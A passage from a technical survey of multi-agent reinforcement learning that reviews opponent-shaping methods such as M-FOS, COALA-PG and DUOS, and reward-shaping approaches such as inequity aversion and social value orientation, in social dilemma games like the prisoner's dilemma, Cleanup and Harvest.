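| Advantage Alignment | Rewards, to estimate its advantages | Close to ordinary policy-gradient learning | Also assumes the partner follows its values; sensitive to β |

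When one developer trains all the agents, this information is available, and Advantage Alignment is the natural first choice because it takes little compute and has worked in the largest games. An agent that meets strangers usually cannot read their parameters. It can estimate a partner's policy from observed actions, though this was less reliable in the Coin Game. But every rule in the table also needs the partner's rewards. In a bargaining experiment, Duque and colleagues had to make both sides' valuations public because their agents would otherwise have had an unfair advantage over ordinary learners.

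All six rules are also still short-sighted about learning. A LOLA agent looks one update ahead, although training may involve thousands. Assuming a larger η extends the forecast only along the partner's current gradient, which will change as both agents learn. LOQA and Advantage Alignment do not forecast the course of learning, and assume that the partner's behaviour follows its current values. If a partner would start cooperating only after a hundred updates of punishment that also lowers the agent's own reward, none of these rules counts the eventual benefit, so the agent has no reason to start punishing. M-FOS and related methods address this by treating each update as a move in a longer game.

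## Learning across many episodes and from varied partners

An agent can count its return over a period long enough to cover all of its partner's learning, instead of looking one update ahead. The partner then becomes part of the agent's environment, and the agent can learn to influence the partner through ordinary reinforcement learning.

Suppose an agent plays 100 episodes of a game with a partner that updates its policy after each one. If the agent punishes defection, it loses 1 reward per episode for the first 20 episodes. By then the partner has learned to cooperate, and the agent gains 1 per episode for the other 80. An agent that counts all 100 episodes expects to gain 60 from punishing, but one that counts only the first 20 expects to lose 20, so it does not punish.

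Discounting can also apply between episodes, separately from the γ that applies within a game. If each episode counts for 0.99 times as much as the one before, the agent still gains 27 by punishing, but at 0.9 it loses 7.6. An agent can therefore be patient within a game but short-sighted about how others learn.

### M-FOS: choosing a policy for each episode

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) describes a method called M-FOS that uses two games, one inside the other. The inner game is an ordinary one, such as the iterated prisoner's dilemma, and each full episode of it is one step of the outer game. After each episode, the partner updates its policy by its usual rule, and M-FOS chooses its own policy for the next episode. Its reward in the outer game is its return from that episode.

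The meta-policy is the rule that chooses these policies. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a policy based only on the previous round consists of five probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The meta-policy takes as input the five probabilities each agent used in the last episode and outputs five new ones for its own agent. Lu and colleagues trained it on sequences of 100 episodes, using either a standard policy-gradient algorithm or a genetic algorithm. Neither algorithm requires a formula for how the partner learns, because the training episodes include the effects of that learning.

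Neural-network policies are too large for the meta-policy to read and write in this way. In the Coin Game, the meta-policy instead receives a record of the last batch of games and outputs a short list of numbers, which the agent's inner policy takes as an extra input.

The table shows the average reward per round in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation pays −1 and mutual defection −2.

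| Partner | M-FOS earns | Partner earns |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

M-FOS first played something like tit-for-tat until the naive learner cooperated often. It then alternated between extortion and plain defection. The naive learner's small updates always lagged behind these switches, so it earned less than it would have from mutual defection. The result against LOLA is less robust. It came from the genetic algorithm, but with the policy-gradient algorithm the two agents ended close to mutual cooperation.

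Lu and colleagues also tested M-FOS against a partner without this lag, which could access M-FOS's next policy and compute nearly the best reply to it. M-FOS still earned −0.71. Its policy resembled the extortion strategies that William Press and Freeman Dyson derived in 2012.

When two M-FOS agents train only against each other, each wrongly treats the other's meta-policy as fixed, just as a naive learner treats its opponent's policy as fixed. Lu and colleagues therefore paired each M-FOS agent with naive learners at first, then gradually replaced the naive learners with other M-FOS agents. Pairs trained on this schedule learned to play roughly tit-for-tat.

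### FURTHER: maximising the long-run average

A lifetime of 100 episodes still has an end, and learning may take longer. Kim, Riemer and colleagues (2022), in *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, removed the limit by replacing the discounted return with the average reward per step over an unlimited time:

ρ = lim (r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T)/T as T → ∞

A discounted return effectively covers about 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 steps at γ = 0.99. The long-run average reward weights every step equally, so a temporary loss does not lower it. It depends only on how the agents behave once their learning has settled.

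Their method, FURTHER, has two parts. The first infers the other agents' policies, and how those policies are changing, from their actions. The second estimates the agent's average reward per step, ρ, and scores each action by the sum of (r − ρ) over all later steps, which measures how much more the agent will collect than its average. When two routes lead to the same average, this sum is higher for the faster one.

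Kim and colleagues tested FURTHER in a game where two players each choose Bach or Stravinsky. Both get nothing if they choose differently. The first player gets 2 if both choose Bach and less if both choose Stravinsky. The second player was a Q-learner that initially preferred Stravinsky. The FURTHER agent kept choosing Bach and earned nothing until the Q-learner switched to Bach. An otherwise similar agent that maximized discounted return instead often settled for Stravinsky. It did worse than FURTHER at every discount factor γ they tried, and its learning became unstable as γ approached 1, so raising γ did not work as a replacement for averaging rewards.

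Holding out for one's preferred outcome is different from cooperating, and two agents would earn nothing while they both held out. In a second game, both agents received the same reward, and pairs of FURTHER agents consistently found the better of two equilibria. The other main experiments were contests, including simulated sumo wrestling, and there was no prisoner's dilemma. The results show that a long view helps an agent influence others, but they provide little evidence about whether it makes selfish agents cooperate.

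MIT's *A far-sighted approach to machine learning* quotes Dong-Ki Kim as saying that transient behaviours "don't matter very much in the long run". This is true if the agents keep interacting long after they finish learning. An agent that meets its partner only a few hundred times may never recover the reward it lost by holding out.

### How extortion can lead to cooperation

M-FOS extorts naive learners but cooperates with copies of itself. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) explain both results with one mechanism. They call an agent learning-aware if it counts its return over many episodes while its partner learns. Their prisoner's dilemma is the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, so mutual cooperation gives each player a reward of 1 and mutual defection gives 0.

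First, learning-aware agents learn to extort naive learners. In one of Press and Dyson's extortion strategies, an agent cooperates with probability 5/7 after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. The partner's payoff then depends on how often the partner itself cooperates.

| Partner cooperates | Extortioner earns | Partner earns |
|---|---|---|
| never | 0 | 0 |
| half the time | 0.64 | 0.21 |
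| always | 1.29 | 0.43 |

Against an extortioner, a naive learner improves its payoff by cooperating more, so it ends up always cooperating and earning 0.43, a third of what the extortioner earns. Meulemans and colleagues found that learning-aware agents arrived at strategies close to extortion, even when they started out always defecting.

In the second step, extortion stops working when two extortioners meet. In the example, each cooperates only 5/7 as often as the other did in the previous round, so cooperation dies out and both earn nothing. But each now has a partner that rewards cooperation. An agent loses 1 by cooperating once more and gets back 2 × 5/7 ≈ 1.43 on average, so both learn to cooperate more. Neither gains by holding back, because the other is not a naive learner that will give in over the following episodes. When Meulemans and colleagues trained two extortioners against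 each other, both became cooperative.

The third step is to train each agent against a mix of naive and learning-aware partners. Naive partners push it away from defection and towards extortion, and learning-aware partners then push it from extortion towards cooperation. Mixed groups learned to cooperate, but groups with only learning-aware agents kept defecting against each other, because no partner changed during a lifetime and so no agent could discover that its behaviour affected what others learned.

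In the mixed group, permanent mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. An agent that always defects can do better by sometimes cooperating after a round in which only its partner cooperated, because this teaches a naive partner that cooperating increases its reward.

Meulemans and colleagues conclude that short-sighted agents are essential for cooperation among far-sighted ones. They call the naive agents short-sighted because those agents consider only the current episode when they learn. Within a game, the naive agents were patient, with a γ of 0.99 or 1 in the experiments with sampled games. Impatient partners would not serve the purpose, because reciprocity cannot make cooperation worthwhile when γ is below c/b, which is 0.5 here.

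The same account explains why M-FOS needed naive partners first and copies of itself later, and why LOLA works best when it looks only a few updates ahead. With so few updates, the partner LOLA simulates stays close to the real one, which is itself an extortioner. When Meulemans and colleagues had LOLA agents look 20 updates ahead, the agents tried to extort each other and both earned little.

### COALA-PG: giving later episodes their proper weight

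These results relied on exact gradients. In larger games, agents have to learn from sampled games, and a naive learner usually averages its update over a batch of B games played in parallel. A single action then has a small effect on what the partner learns, but that effect carries over into all B games afterwards.

Suppose B = 16, and that defecting in one game gains an agent 1 now but lowers its later reward by 0.1 in every game. In total, the agent loses 1.6 to gain 1. A learner that follows each game separately sees only a gain of 1 and a loss of 0.1, so it learns to defect. Meulemans and colleagues corrected this in a learning rule called COALA-PG, which gives an action in game b the weight

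(1/B) × [rest of this episode's reward in game b + all later episodes' reward in all B games]

M-FOS's policy-gradient rule also averages the later rewards over the batch, but it does not divide the current episode's reward by the batch size B. With a batch of 16 games, this gives the current episode 16 times too much weight.

Meulemans and colleagues tested the rule with recurrent networks that could remember every earlier episode with the same partner. Each lifetime had 20 episodes of ten rounds, and 75 per cent of partners were naive learners. Agents received no information about which kind of partner they had. COALA-PG agents extorted the naive learners and cooperated with each other. The same networks trained with M-FOS's rule, or with a rule that ignored the batch, ended up defecting.

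The researchers also used CleanUp-lite, a two-player version of Cleanup on a grid of 20 squares. COALA-PG agents divided the cleaning more fairly between themselves and froze each other with a beam less often than agents trained with the other methods. When paired with a naive partner, a COALA-PG agent left most of the cleaning to it. The naive partner still earned more than it did with agents trained with the other methods, because the river was cleaner and there was less fighting.

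The main result has proved hard to reproduce. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, had to rebuild COALA-PG without the original code. Their version extorted naive learners as reported, but it scored 0.035 in the test of cooperation in mixed groups, below the pass mark of 0.5 they had set. Their reconstruction may differ from the original in an important way. Until someone resolves this, the exact-gradient results support the mechanism better than the results with sampled games do.

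### Adaptation within an episode

COALA-PG still requires a designer to supply naive learners, replay their learning many times and keep them separate from the learning-aware agents. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, several of whom also worked on COALA-PG, argue that none of this is necessary if agents can adapt to a partner during a single game.

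Their agents played a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds with the same payoffs as before. In half of its games, an agent played another learning agent. In the other half, its partner followed a fixed policy of five random probabilities, one for the first round and one for each outcome of the previous round. An agent could remember the whole game but was not told who its partner was. To do well, it had to work out from the first rounds what kind of partner it faced and adjust.

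They tried two learning algorithms, each with ten random seeds:

- A2C is a standard actor-critic method, with which each agent maximised only its own return.
- Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI) trains a network to predict the next observation, reward and action in a game. To choose an action, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and makes actions with better simulated returns more likely. The network then trains on the resulting games, which makes the improved behaviour its new starting point.

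Agents trained with either algorithm learned to cooperate with each other. Weis and colleagues then removed one part of the design at a time. Without the random partners, the agents ended in mutual defection. They also ended in mutual defection when the researchers kept the random partners but told each agent whom it was facing, by giving it the partner's exact probabilities if the partner was fixed or a marker if it was another learner. An agent with this information does not need to learn from its partner's behaviour during the game. The second result is more informative because the agents met the same variety of partners and still failed to cooperate.

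To explain why adaptation matters, Weis and colleagues rebuilt the process in stages. They first trained a PPI agent only against random fixed partners. It learned to recognise its partner during a game and switch to the best reply, even though its network weights stayed fixed within the game. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one by making cooperation its best reply while keeping the larger share of the gain.

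The frozen agent had replaced the naive learner. A naive learner changes its weights over many episodes in response to reward. The frozen agent also responded to reward, but it changed its behaviour over a few dozen rounds using only its memory of the game, and this adaptation made it just as easy to extort. A 100-round game was therefore long enough for the new agent to experience the whole effect of its behaviour on its partner.

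Finally, they trained two extortioners against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation during a game, and the weight updates then made this more cooperative behaviour permanent. In the full mixture, every learning agent adapts quickly within a game, which lets others shape it, and learns slowly across games how to shape them.

The final stage was less reliable with A2C. Its extortioners moved towards cooperation at first, but with some random seeds they later returned to defection. The game's fixed length also calls for caution, because a known last round undermines cooperation. Weis and colleagues consider 100 rounds long enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end, but a more capable agent might count the rounds.

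### DUOS: discovering an update rule

M-FOS, COALA-PG and the agents of Weis and colleagues all store how they respond to partners in a network that must be retrained for each new game. Lee and colleagues instead looked for a separate update rule that could train a new agent, as LOLA's formula does. Their rule, DUOS (Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping), is a small network that changes the agent's policy after every match of 20 rounds.

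For each of the five situations in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the rule reads

- how much of the match the agent spent in that situation
- how often the partner cooperated there
- the agent's own probability of cooperating there
- the agent's average reward there.

It also reads the agent's own payoff table, keeps a memory of earlier matches, and outputs a change in the log-odds of cooperating in each situation. It never receives the partner's policy, parameters, rewards or learning rule, whereas LOLA and its successors need at least the partner's rewards.

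Lee and colleagues trained the rule on lifetimes of 100 matches, each starting from a random policy, to maximise

J = E[w₀V₀ + w₁V₁ + … + w₁₀₀V₁₀₀]

where V_k is the value of the agent's policy after k updates. The weights w_k come from averaging performance over the first 10, 25, 50 and 100 updates and then averaging those four results. Early policies count in all four averages and the last ones in only one, so V₀ has 16 times the weight of V₁₀₀. Training therefore favours rules that work quickly, and a rule that accepts long losses for a distant gain will score badly.

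The first stage of training gave 40 per cent of the weight to games against a copy, 40 per cent to games against naive learners, and the rest to games against partners that almost always cooperated or almost always defected. Six rounds of training against exploiters followed. In each round, Lee and colleagues froze the rule and trained a new opponent to earn as much as possible against it. This opponent could see the DUOS agent's current policy. They then added the opponent to the pool of partners and resumed training the rule.

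The exploiters helped most in matching pennies, a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. There, a newly trained exploiter's margin over a standard reference strategy fell from 0.376 to 0.144. In the prisoner's dilemma it fell from 0.106 to 0.078, a change small enough to be due to chance.

### The DUOS tournament

Lee and colleagues entered DUOS in tournaments in five games. In the prisoner's dilemma, players received a reward of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 5 for defecting against a cooperator. Each pair played 50 matches per lifetime. The table shows the average reward per round in some of the pairings.

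| Partner | DUOS earns | Partner earns |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | 3.96 | 0.90 |
| DUOS | 2.93 | 2.93 |
| LOLA | 2.58 | 2.76 |
| SHAPER | 1.93 | 2.13 |
| M-FOS | 1.73 | 2.00 |

DUOS came first of nine methods, with an average reward of 2.18 against the other entrants, ahead of LOLA with 1.96. It earned less than its partner in six of its eight pairings, but a tournament score depends on an agent's own reward rather than its margin over its partner. Much of DUOS's lead came from exploiting the naive learner. Without the pairings against that learner, DUOS would have averaged 1.93 and LOLA 1.83. No two different methods reached full mutual cooperation, so even the best agents cooperated reliably only with agents using the same method.

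By the end of a lifetime, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9 per cent of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4 per cent. To find out how DUOS achieved this, Lee and colleagues played its final policy unchanged from the first match. The naive learner then ended up cooperating in only 14.1 per cent of rounds. The final policy alone does not reward cooperation enough, so DUOS must have drawn the naive learner into cooperating by changing its policy over time.

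The five games use different scoring scales, so Lee and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from 0 for the worst entrant to 1 for the best. DUOS averaged 0.815, SHAPER 0.713, M-FOS 0.614 and the naive learner 0.391. They left out LOQA and Advantage Alignment because they could not reproduce those methods' published results in the prisoner's dilemma.

DUOS played Chicken and Stag Hunt using the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma, without further training. It came third of seven in Chicken and fifth of seven in Stag Hunt, where it still earned 3.42 out of a possible 4. In a smaller field without SHAPER, rules trained on those games scored higher than the transferred rule, by 2.11 to 1.81 in Chicken and 3.67 to 3.42 in Stag Hunt. But the rule trained on Chicken learned to give way to aggressive opponents, which made it far easier to exploit.

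DUOS did not shape its partners in the Coin Game. The game has too many situations for the rule to adjust each one separately, so it could only scale the steps of an ordinary policy-gradient learner up or down. The rule learned to leave the steps almost unchanged, and DUOS came third of five.

### Joint credit, exploited partners and training cost

DUOS agents cooperated with their own copies in 93.4 per cent of rounds, but their training made this easier than it would be for purely self-interested agents. In games between copies, Lee and colleagues credited both agents with the average of their two values. When one agent exploits the other, that average is (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation, so agents have no incentive to defect in this part of the training.

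One argument for joint credit is that a rule that plays both sides of a symmetric game can raise its expected return only by raising the average return of the two sides. Joint credit suits a developer who will deploy many copies of one agent, but it provides weaker evidence about agents from competing developers, each trained on its own reward. M-FOS and the agents of Weis and colleagues learned to cooperate without joint credit.

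The exploitation of naive learners is harder to remove, because agents first move away from defection in response to the pressure to extort these learners. M-FOS and DUOS both left naive learners with less reward than mutual defection would have given them. A person or a simpler program that adjusts to whatever earns the most reward could be exploited in the same way. Tests between copies of an agent would not reveal this, so a designer also needs to test the agents with unfamiliar partners that adapt.

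The training can also take a lot of computation, since each lifetime replays a partner's learning from the start. Lee and colleagues followed the original code and trained M-FOS for self-play in the prisoner's dilemma on about 4.2 million lifetimes of 100 episodes each. DUOS needed about a million lifetimes, not counting those used to train the exploiters. This much training is feasible when a partner's policy is five numbers. Even in CleanUp-lite, naive learners starting from scratch would have learned too slowly, so Meulemans and colleagues started them as copies of the trained agents in the mixed groups.

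Agents that adapt within a game do not need their partners to be retrained for every lifetime. The PPI agents learned from about 800,000 games of 100 rounds, including those used for their initial training, although they also had to simulate future rounds before every move. But Weis and colleagues tested this only in the two-player prisoner's dilemma, where 100 rounds are plenty to learn how a partner plays. In Harvest, an agent might need most of an episode to see whether its neighbours are restrained, and the field could be bare by then.

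## Changing what each agent is rewarded for

LOLA, COALA-PG and similar rules change how an agent learns, but not the reward it receives from the game. A designer who controls the training can also change the reward, so that an ordinary learning algorithm leads each agent to cooperate.

### Paying every agent the group's total

The simplest change is to give every agent the sum of all the agents' rewards. In the earlier example of five agents sharing a field, even a perfectly patient agent picked an apple worth 1, because its share of the four apples lost later was only a fifth. If it receives the group's total, its return falls by the whole loss, so it doesn't pick the apple. All five agents have the same return, so none can raise its own by lowering another's. This change doesn't fix impatience, however. At γ = 0.9 the agent still picks the apple, as it did when it was alone in the field.

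The group reward also makes learning harder, because the total depends on other agents' actions that the learning agent can't see. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, call these unexplained changes spurious rewards and note that the problem gets worse as teams grow. If the agents' scores vary independently with equal variance, the total of five scores has five times the variance of one. An agent then needs about five times as many episodes to measure the effect of its own choices with the same precision.

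Some agents respond by doing nothing. Sunehag and colleagues named this the "lazy agent" problem after training a single central learner to control two agents. One agent learned a useful policy, and the other stopped trying things out because its attempts interfered with the first agent and lowered the team's reward. They compare it to a football team that trains on goals scored, where the weaker player's shots are worse on average, so that player learns not to shoot and never improves.

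Teams of language-model agents have the same problem. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes sub-agents that contribute almost nothing but receive equal credit under a shared reward. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) traces laziness in joint reasoning tasks to the loss function of GRPO, a common algorithm for training language models. The paper counters this laziness by estimating how much each agent influenced the result.

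Older remedies also try to work out each agent's contribution. A difference reward rewards an agent only for the change its action made to the team's total reward, but calculating it requires detailed knowledge of the system. Sunehag and colleagues instead gave each agent a network that scores its possible actions based on what that agent has seen. During training, the scores of the chosen actions must add up to the team's expected return, and afterwards each agent takes its highest-scoring action. With some additions, such as shared network weights, this method consistently beat both central control and independent learning in a series of two-player games.

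Some agents may end up with nothing even when the group's total reward is high. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on their own reward plus a multiple of everyone else's. In Cleanup, every solution they found with a total above 20 left at least one agent without a positive score. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, found a similar split with a newer learning algorithm. Their five agents produced 1,530 apples per episode when each one's reward included the others', but the two poorest did 96 per cent of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing. This may be acceptable if one company owns all five agents, but not if each agent collects apples for a different person.

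### Inequity aversion

Hughes and colleagues penalized unequal rewards instead of pooling them. They adapted a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed in 1999 to explain human behaviour in bargaining and public goods experiments. Agent i trains on

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

where rᵢ is its reward from the game, N is the number of agents, and the sums run over the other agents. The α term penalizes an agent for being behind others and the β term for being ahead. Hughes and colleagues compare the two terms to envy and guilt.

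The comparison uses smoothed rewards, because agents rarely pick apples at the same moment. At each step, an agent's smoothed reward changes to

eᵢ ← γλeᵢ + rᵢ

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, for example, an apple counts for half as much after about 11 steps.

Suppose one agent's smoothed reward is 10, including the apple it has just picked, and the other four agents are each at 4. With β = 0.05, its guilt penalty is 0.05 × (6 + 6 + 6 + 6)/4 = 0.3, so an apple worth 1 counts as 0.7 in training. The penalty continues for as long as the agent stays ahead. Each extra apple widens the lead by 1, which adds 0.05 to the penalty immediately and slightly less at every later step. With the same γ and λ, these additions total about 0.73, so an extra apple is worth only about 0.27 to an agent that is already ahead.

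The envy penalty can be much larger. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. At α = 5, each of the four trailing agents has an envy penalty of 5 × 6/4 = 7.5 per step. If one of them fines the leader, its penalty falls to 3.75, even though fining lowers its own reward and puts it slightly behind the other three. So envy gives an agent a reason to punish even though punishing earns nothing in the game.

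The guilt term helped mainly in Cleanup, and the envy term mainly in Harvest. In Cleanup, groups of five agents with the guilt term learned to have two of them clean consistently. Cleaning is the quickest way for an agent to reduce its lead, because it makes apples grow for the others. The envy term did not help there, since fining a free-rider does not make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, guilt brought only a small improvement, but envy worked well even when only one agent in five had it, because that agent fined the others when they over-picked. The fines themselves greatly reduced the group's reward. Jaques and colleagues report total rewards of 275 in Cleanup and 750 in Harvest with inequity aversion, compared with 89 and 485 for their own selfish learners.

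A simple model in Hughes and colleagues' appendix may explain why guilt promotes cooperation only when many agents already cooperate. Suppose that defectors earn d in the short term, cooperators earn a smaller amount c, and a share s of the group cooperates. A defector earns s(d − c) more than the group average. If guilt reduces its reward by k times that lead, cooperating is the better short-term choice when s is above 1/k. With k = 2, more than half the group must already be cooperating. Hughes and colleagues argue that early learning produces several cooperators in Cleanup but not in Harvest.

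### Delaying the penalty

Inequity aversion makes defecting less rewarding and penalizes it soon afterward, whereas the damage to the field or river may take hundreds of steps to appear. To test whether the timing matters, Hughes and colleagues delayed the same penalties. Guilt then no longer raised the group's return in Cleanup, and envy no longer led to effective policing in Harvest.

The agents still received the penalties, so making defection less rewarding was not enough by itself. Discounting also makes a delayed penalty count for less, but a short delay makes little difference at γ = 0.99. More likely, the agents could no longer tell which action had caused the penalty. Hughes and colleagues describe inequity aversion as an "early warning system". It moves the penalty for later damage to the moment of choice, so the agent does not have to learn the long chain of events that connects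 its choice to the damage.

A penalty can therefore help agents that are short-sighted because they fail at temporal credit assignment. It does less for agents with a low discount factor, because part of the penalty arrives over later steps. In the example above, the total penalty to the leading agent for an extra apple is 0.73 at γ = 0.99 but 0.07 at γ = 0.5. At γ = 0.5, β would have to be about 0.76 to make picking the apple not worthwhile.

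### Social value orientation

Psychologists use social value orientation to describe how people weigh their own outcomes against those of others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a reward with a target angle θ*:

uᵢ = rᵢ − w · |θ* − θ|, where θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

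They smoothed the rewards in the same way as Hughes and colleagues, and w sets the strength of the penalty. An agent with a target of 0° prefers to have all the reward itself, one with a target of 45° prefers equal shares, and one with a target of 90° prefers that the others get everything. If an agent's reward is 10 and the others' average is 4, the angle is about 22°, which is 23° short of a 45° target.

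McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at random for each episode. In some populations all agents had the same target, and in others the targets varied around a mean. The table shows the group's total reward, with equality in brackets, where 1 means equal shares. HarvestPatch is a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples.

| Targets | Cleanup | HarvestPatch |
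|---|---|---|
| All 0° | −10 (0.16) | 588 (0.90) |
| All 45° | 1 (0.54) | 666 (0.97) |
| All 90° | 564 (0.41) | 1,553 (0.29) |
| Varied, mean 45° | 6 (0.38) | 764 (0.95) |
| Varied, mean 75° | 1,939 (0.87) | 1,168 (0.76) |

Giving agents a preference for equal shares had almost no effect in Cleanup, possibly because the angle measures only proportions. Agents with one apple each meet the 45° target just as well as agents with a hundred each. Purely altruistic populations did much better but shared the apples very unequally. Every agent preferred the others to have the apples, but someone had to pick them, so most agents cleaned while a few specialized in eating.

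McKee and colleagues conclude that diversity helps agents avoid this split. However, they trained no population in which every agent had a target of 75°, so the good results in the last row may come from the lower average target rather than the variation. They tested only one mean, 45°, both with and without variation, and the variation made little difference there compared with the spread between runs. Their evidence about individual agents is better. In the varied populations they examined, agents with higher targets cleaned more, left more of the last apples in a patch, and more often went to clean while apples were still available.

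### When the agents are unequal

Rewarding agents for equality can backfire when they earn different amounts for the same behaviour. *Fairness over Equality* describes a Harvest experiment in which five agents earned 0.5 per apple and five earned 1.5. With inequity aversion, the low earners received such heavy penalties for being behind that they stopped moving. With a social value orientation of 45°, the low earners aimed their beams at the high earners, because removing them from play narrowed the gap.

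The proposed correction compares each agent's smoothed reward with the range it has experienced so far:

(eᵢ − lowest eᵢ) / (highest eᵢ − lowest eᵢ)

In a prisoner's dilemma where the second prisoner gets five extra years for an earlier conviction whatever happens, the two serve one year and six years if both stay silent. The raw figures make the second prisoner look badly treated, but after rescaling both score 0.67, because each got the second-best of their own four possible outcomes. *Fairness over Equality* combines this rescaling with a stronger social term for agents with more influence on the environment, and lets agents estimate others' rewards from local information. With these changes, low earners in Harvest no longer singled out high earners, and returns rose. The designer still has to choose each agent's weight by hand.

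### Counting future rewards

Smoothed rewards can mislead agents because they count only past rewards. An agent that has just eaten looks richer than one that has just cleaned the river, even if the cleaning agent is about to have plenty of apples. Mohamed and colleagues found that agents with a strong guilt term stopped eating altogether in Cleanup.

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, use the agents' future returns instead. For two agents with positive returns R₁ and R₂, agent 1 learns to maximize

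u₁ = (a·R₁^ρ + (1 − a)·R₂^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight a sets how selfish the agent is, and ρ sets how much it dislikes inequality. At ρ = 1, u₁ is an ordinary weighted average, and lower values of ρ penalize unequal returns. The method handles negative returns separately and subtracts the result. For Cleanup, Wei and colleagues chose a = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. The table shows how that agent values different ways of dividing 20 apples.

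| Own return | Other's return | Value at ρ = 1 | Value at ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 10 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 16 | 12.4 | 11.0 |
| 0 | 20 | 14.0 | 3.4 |

At ρ = 1, the agent does best by giving everything away, the kind of altruism that split McKee and colleagues' populations into workers and eaters. At ρ = 0.2, the agent is still generous but strongly prefers that both get something.

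Wei and colleagues compared this method with selfish learners, inequity-averse agents, and agents that received the group's average reward. Two agents played each game, and cleaning attempts in Cleanup failed half the time. The table shows the pair's total reward per step.

| Reward | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Group average | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.43 |
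| Future returns with fairness | 0.31 | 0.72 |

With the new method, both agents cleaned in nine of ten runs, compared with two with inequity aversion. With the group average, one agent did the cleaning in every run while the other ate nearly all the apples. The advantage was smaller in ordinary Cleanup, where both agents cleaned in six of ten runs with the new method and three with inequity aversion. The Harvest figures come from a single random seed. When Wei and colleagues tried five agents in Harvest, even a very strong preference for fairness did not completely stop performance from declining. Larger groups also bring back spurious rewards because each agent's training signal depends on what all the others earn.

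All these methods assume that each agent can see the others' rewards, but cars from different manufacturers, for example, would have no reason to share theirs. Mohamed and colleagues therefore had each agent learn a model of its own reward and apply it to what it saw others do. An agent that has learned that an apple is worth 1 can recognize that another agent earns 1 by eating one. Each agent also estimated the future rewards it would expect in another agent's position. With inequity aversion based on these estimates, each of the five agents in Cleanup did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples. Together they ate about 12 per cent fewer apples than the group that split into cleaners and eaters, which ate 1,530.

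The method is less reliable elsewhere. In Harvest, agents that learned from others' true rewards produced the most apples, but inequity aversion based on true rewards did very badly, with a total of −1,935 for seven agents. When agents could see only part of the map, looking ahead caused the inequity-averse groups to collapse because they reacted to gaps that did not exist. The agents also had to see one another's observations and actions during training, which separate companies may not want to share either.

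### Rewarding influence and reciprocity

Jaques and colleagues gave agents an intrinsic reward for actions that changed what other agents were likely to do next. In a test where one agent could free another from a box, selfish learners never did so, while influence-seeking agents did in 88 per cent of episodes. The method's best totals, 392 in Cleanup and 1,073 in Harvest, were higher than those with inequity aversion, but no single version of the method beat inequity aversion in both games. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) object in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* that this reward does not distinguish helping another agent from harming it.

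Their own agent, the Reciprocator, gets a reward for returning help and harm. For each action, it estimates how much the action changed the other agent's expected return compared with what the acting agent usually does. It keeps a running balance:

new balance = old balance + partner's effect on it − its effect on the partner

and its intrinsic reward is

old balance × its effect on the partner

Suppose the balance starts at zero and the partner's action raises the Reciprocator's expected return by 2. The balance is now 2, so the Reciprocator gets an intrinsic reward of 2 for helping the partner by 1 and −2 for harming it by 1. If the partner had lowered the expected return by 2 instead, the balance would be −2, and the Reciprocator would get a reward of 2 for harming the partner by 1. In both cases, the rewarded response moves the balance closer to zero, from 2 to 1 or from −2 to −1, which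 limits how long the agent keeps rewarding or punishing its partner.

As with opponent shaping, the partner therefore learns that helpful actions lead to better returns, but the Reciprocator does not have to predict its partner's updates. In the Coin Game, pairs of Reciprocators earned about 8 per 32 steps, whereas LOLA agents that had to infer their partner's policy had earned about 2. A Reciprocator also taught a naive learner to collect mostly coins of its own colour.

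The method has a weakness with partners that cooperate reliably. When their cooperation is predictable, their actions are no better than usual, so they add nothing to the balance. The game's own rewards then dominate, and the Reciprocator starts to exploit its partner until the resulting changes in the balance push the Reciprocator back towards cooperation. Zhou and colleagues saw this cycle repeat with a naive learner. The experiments involved only two agents, each of which could see everything, and the designers chose the weight of the intrinsic reward by hand.

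### Exploitation and self-interest

An agent that values others' rewards is vulnerable to agents that don't. Hughes and colleagues describe their agents with the guilt term as "quite exploitable", and nearly every agent in a Cleanup group had to have the term for it to work.

Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, analyses altruism in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma using a payoff of the form

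own payoff + v × other's payoff

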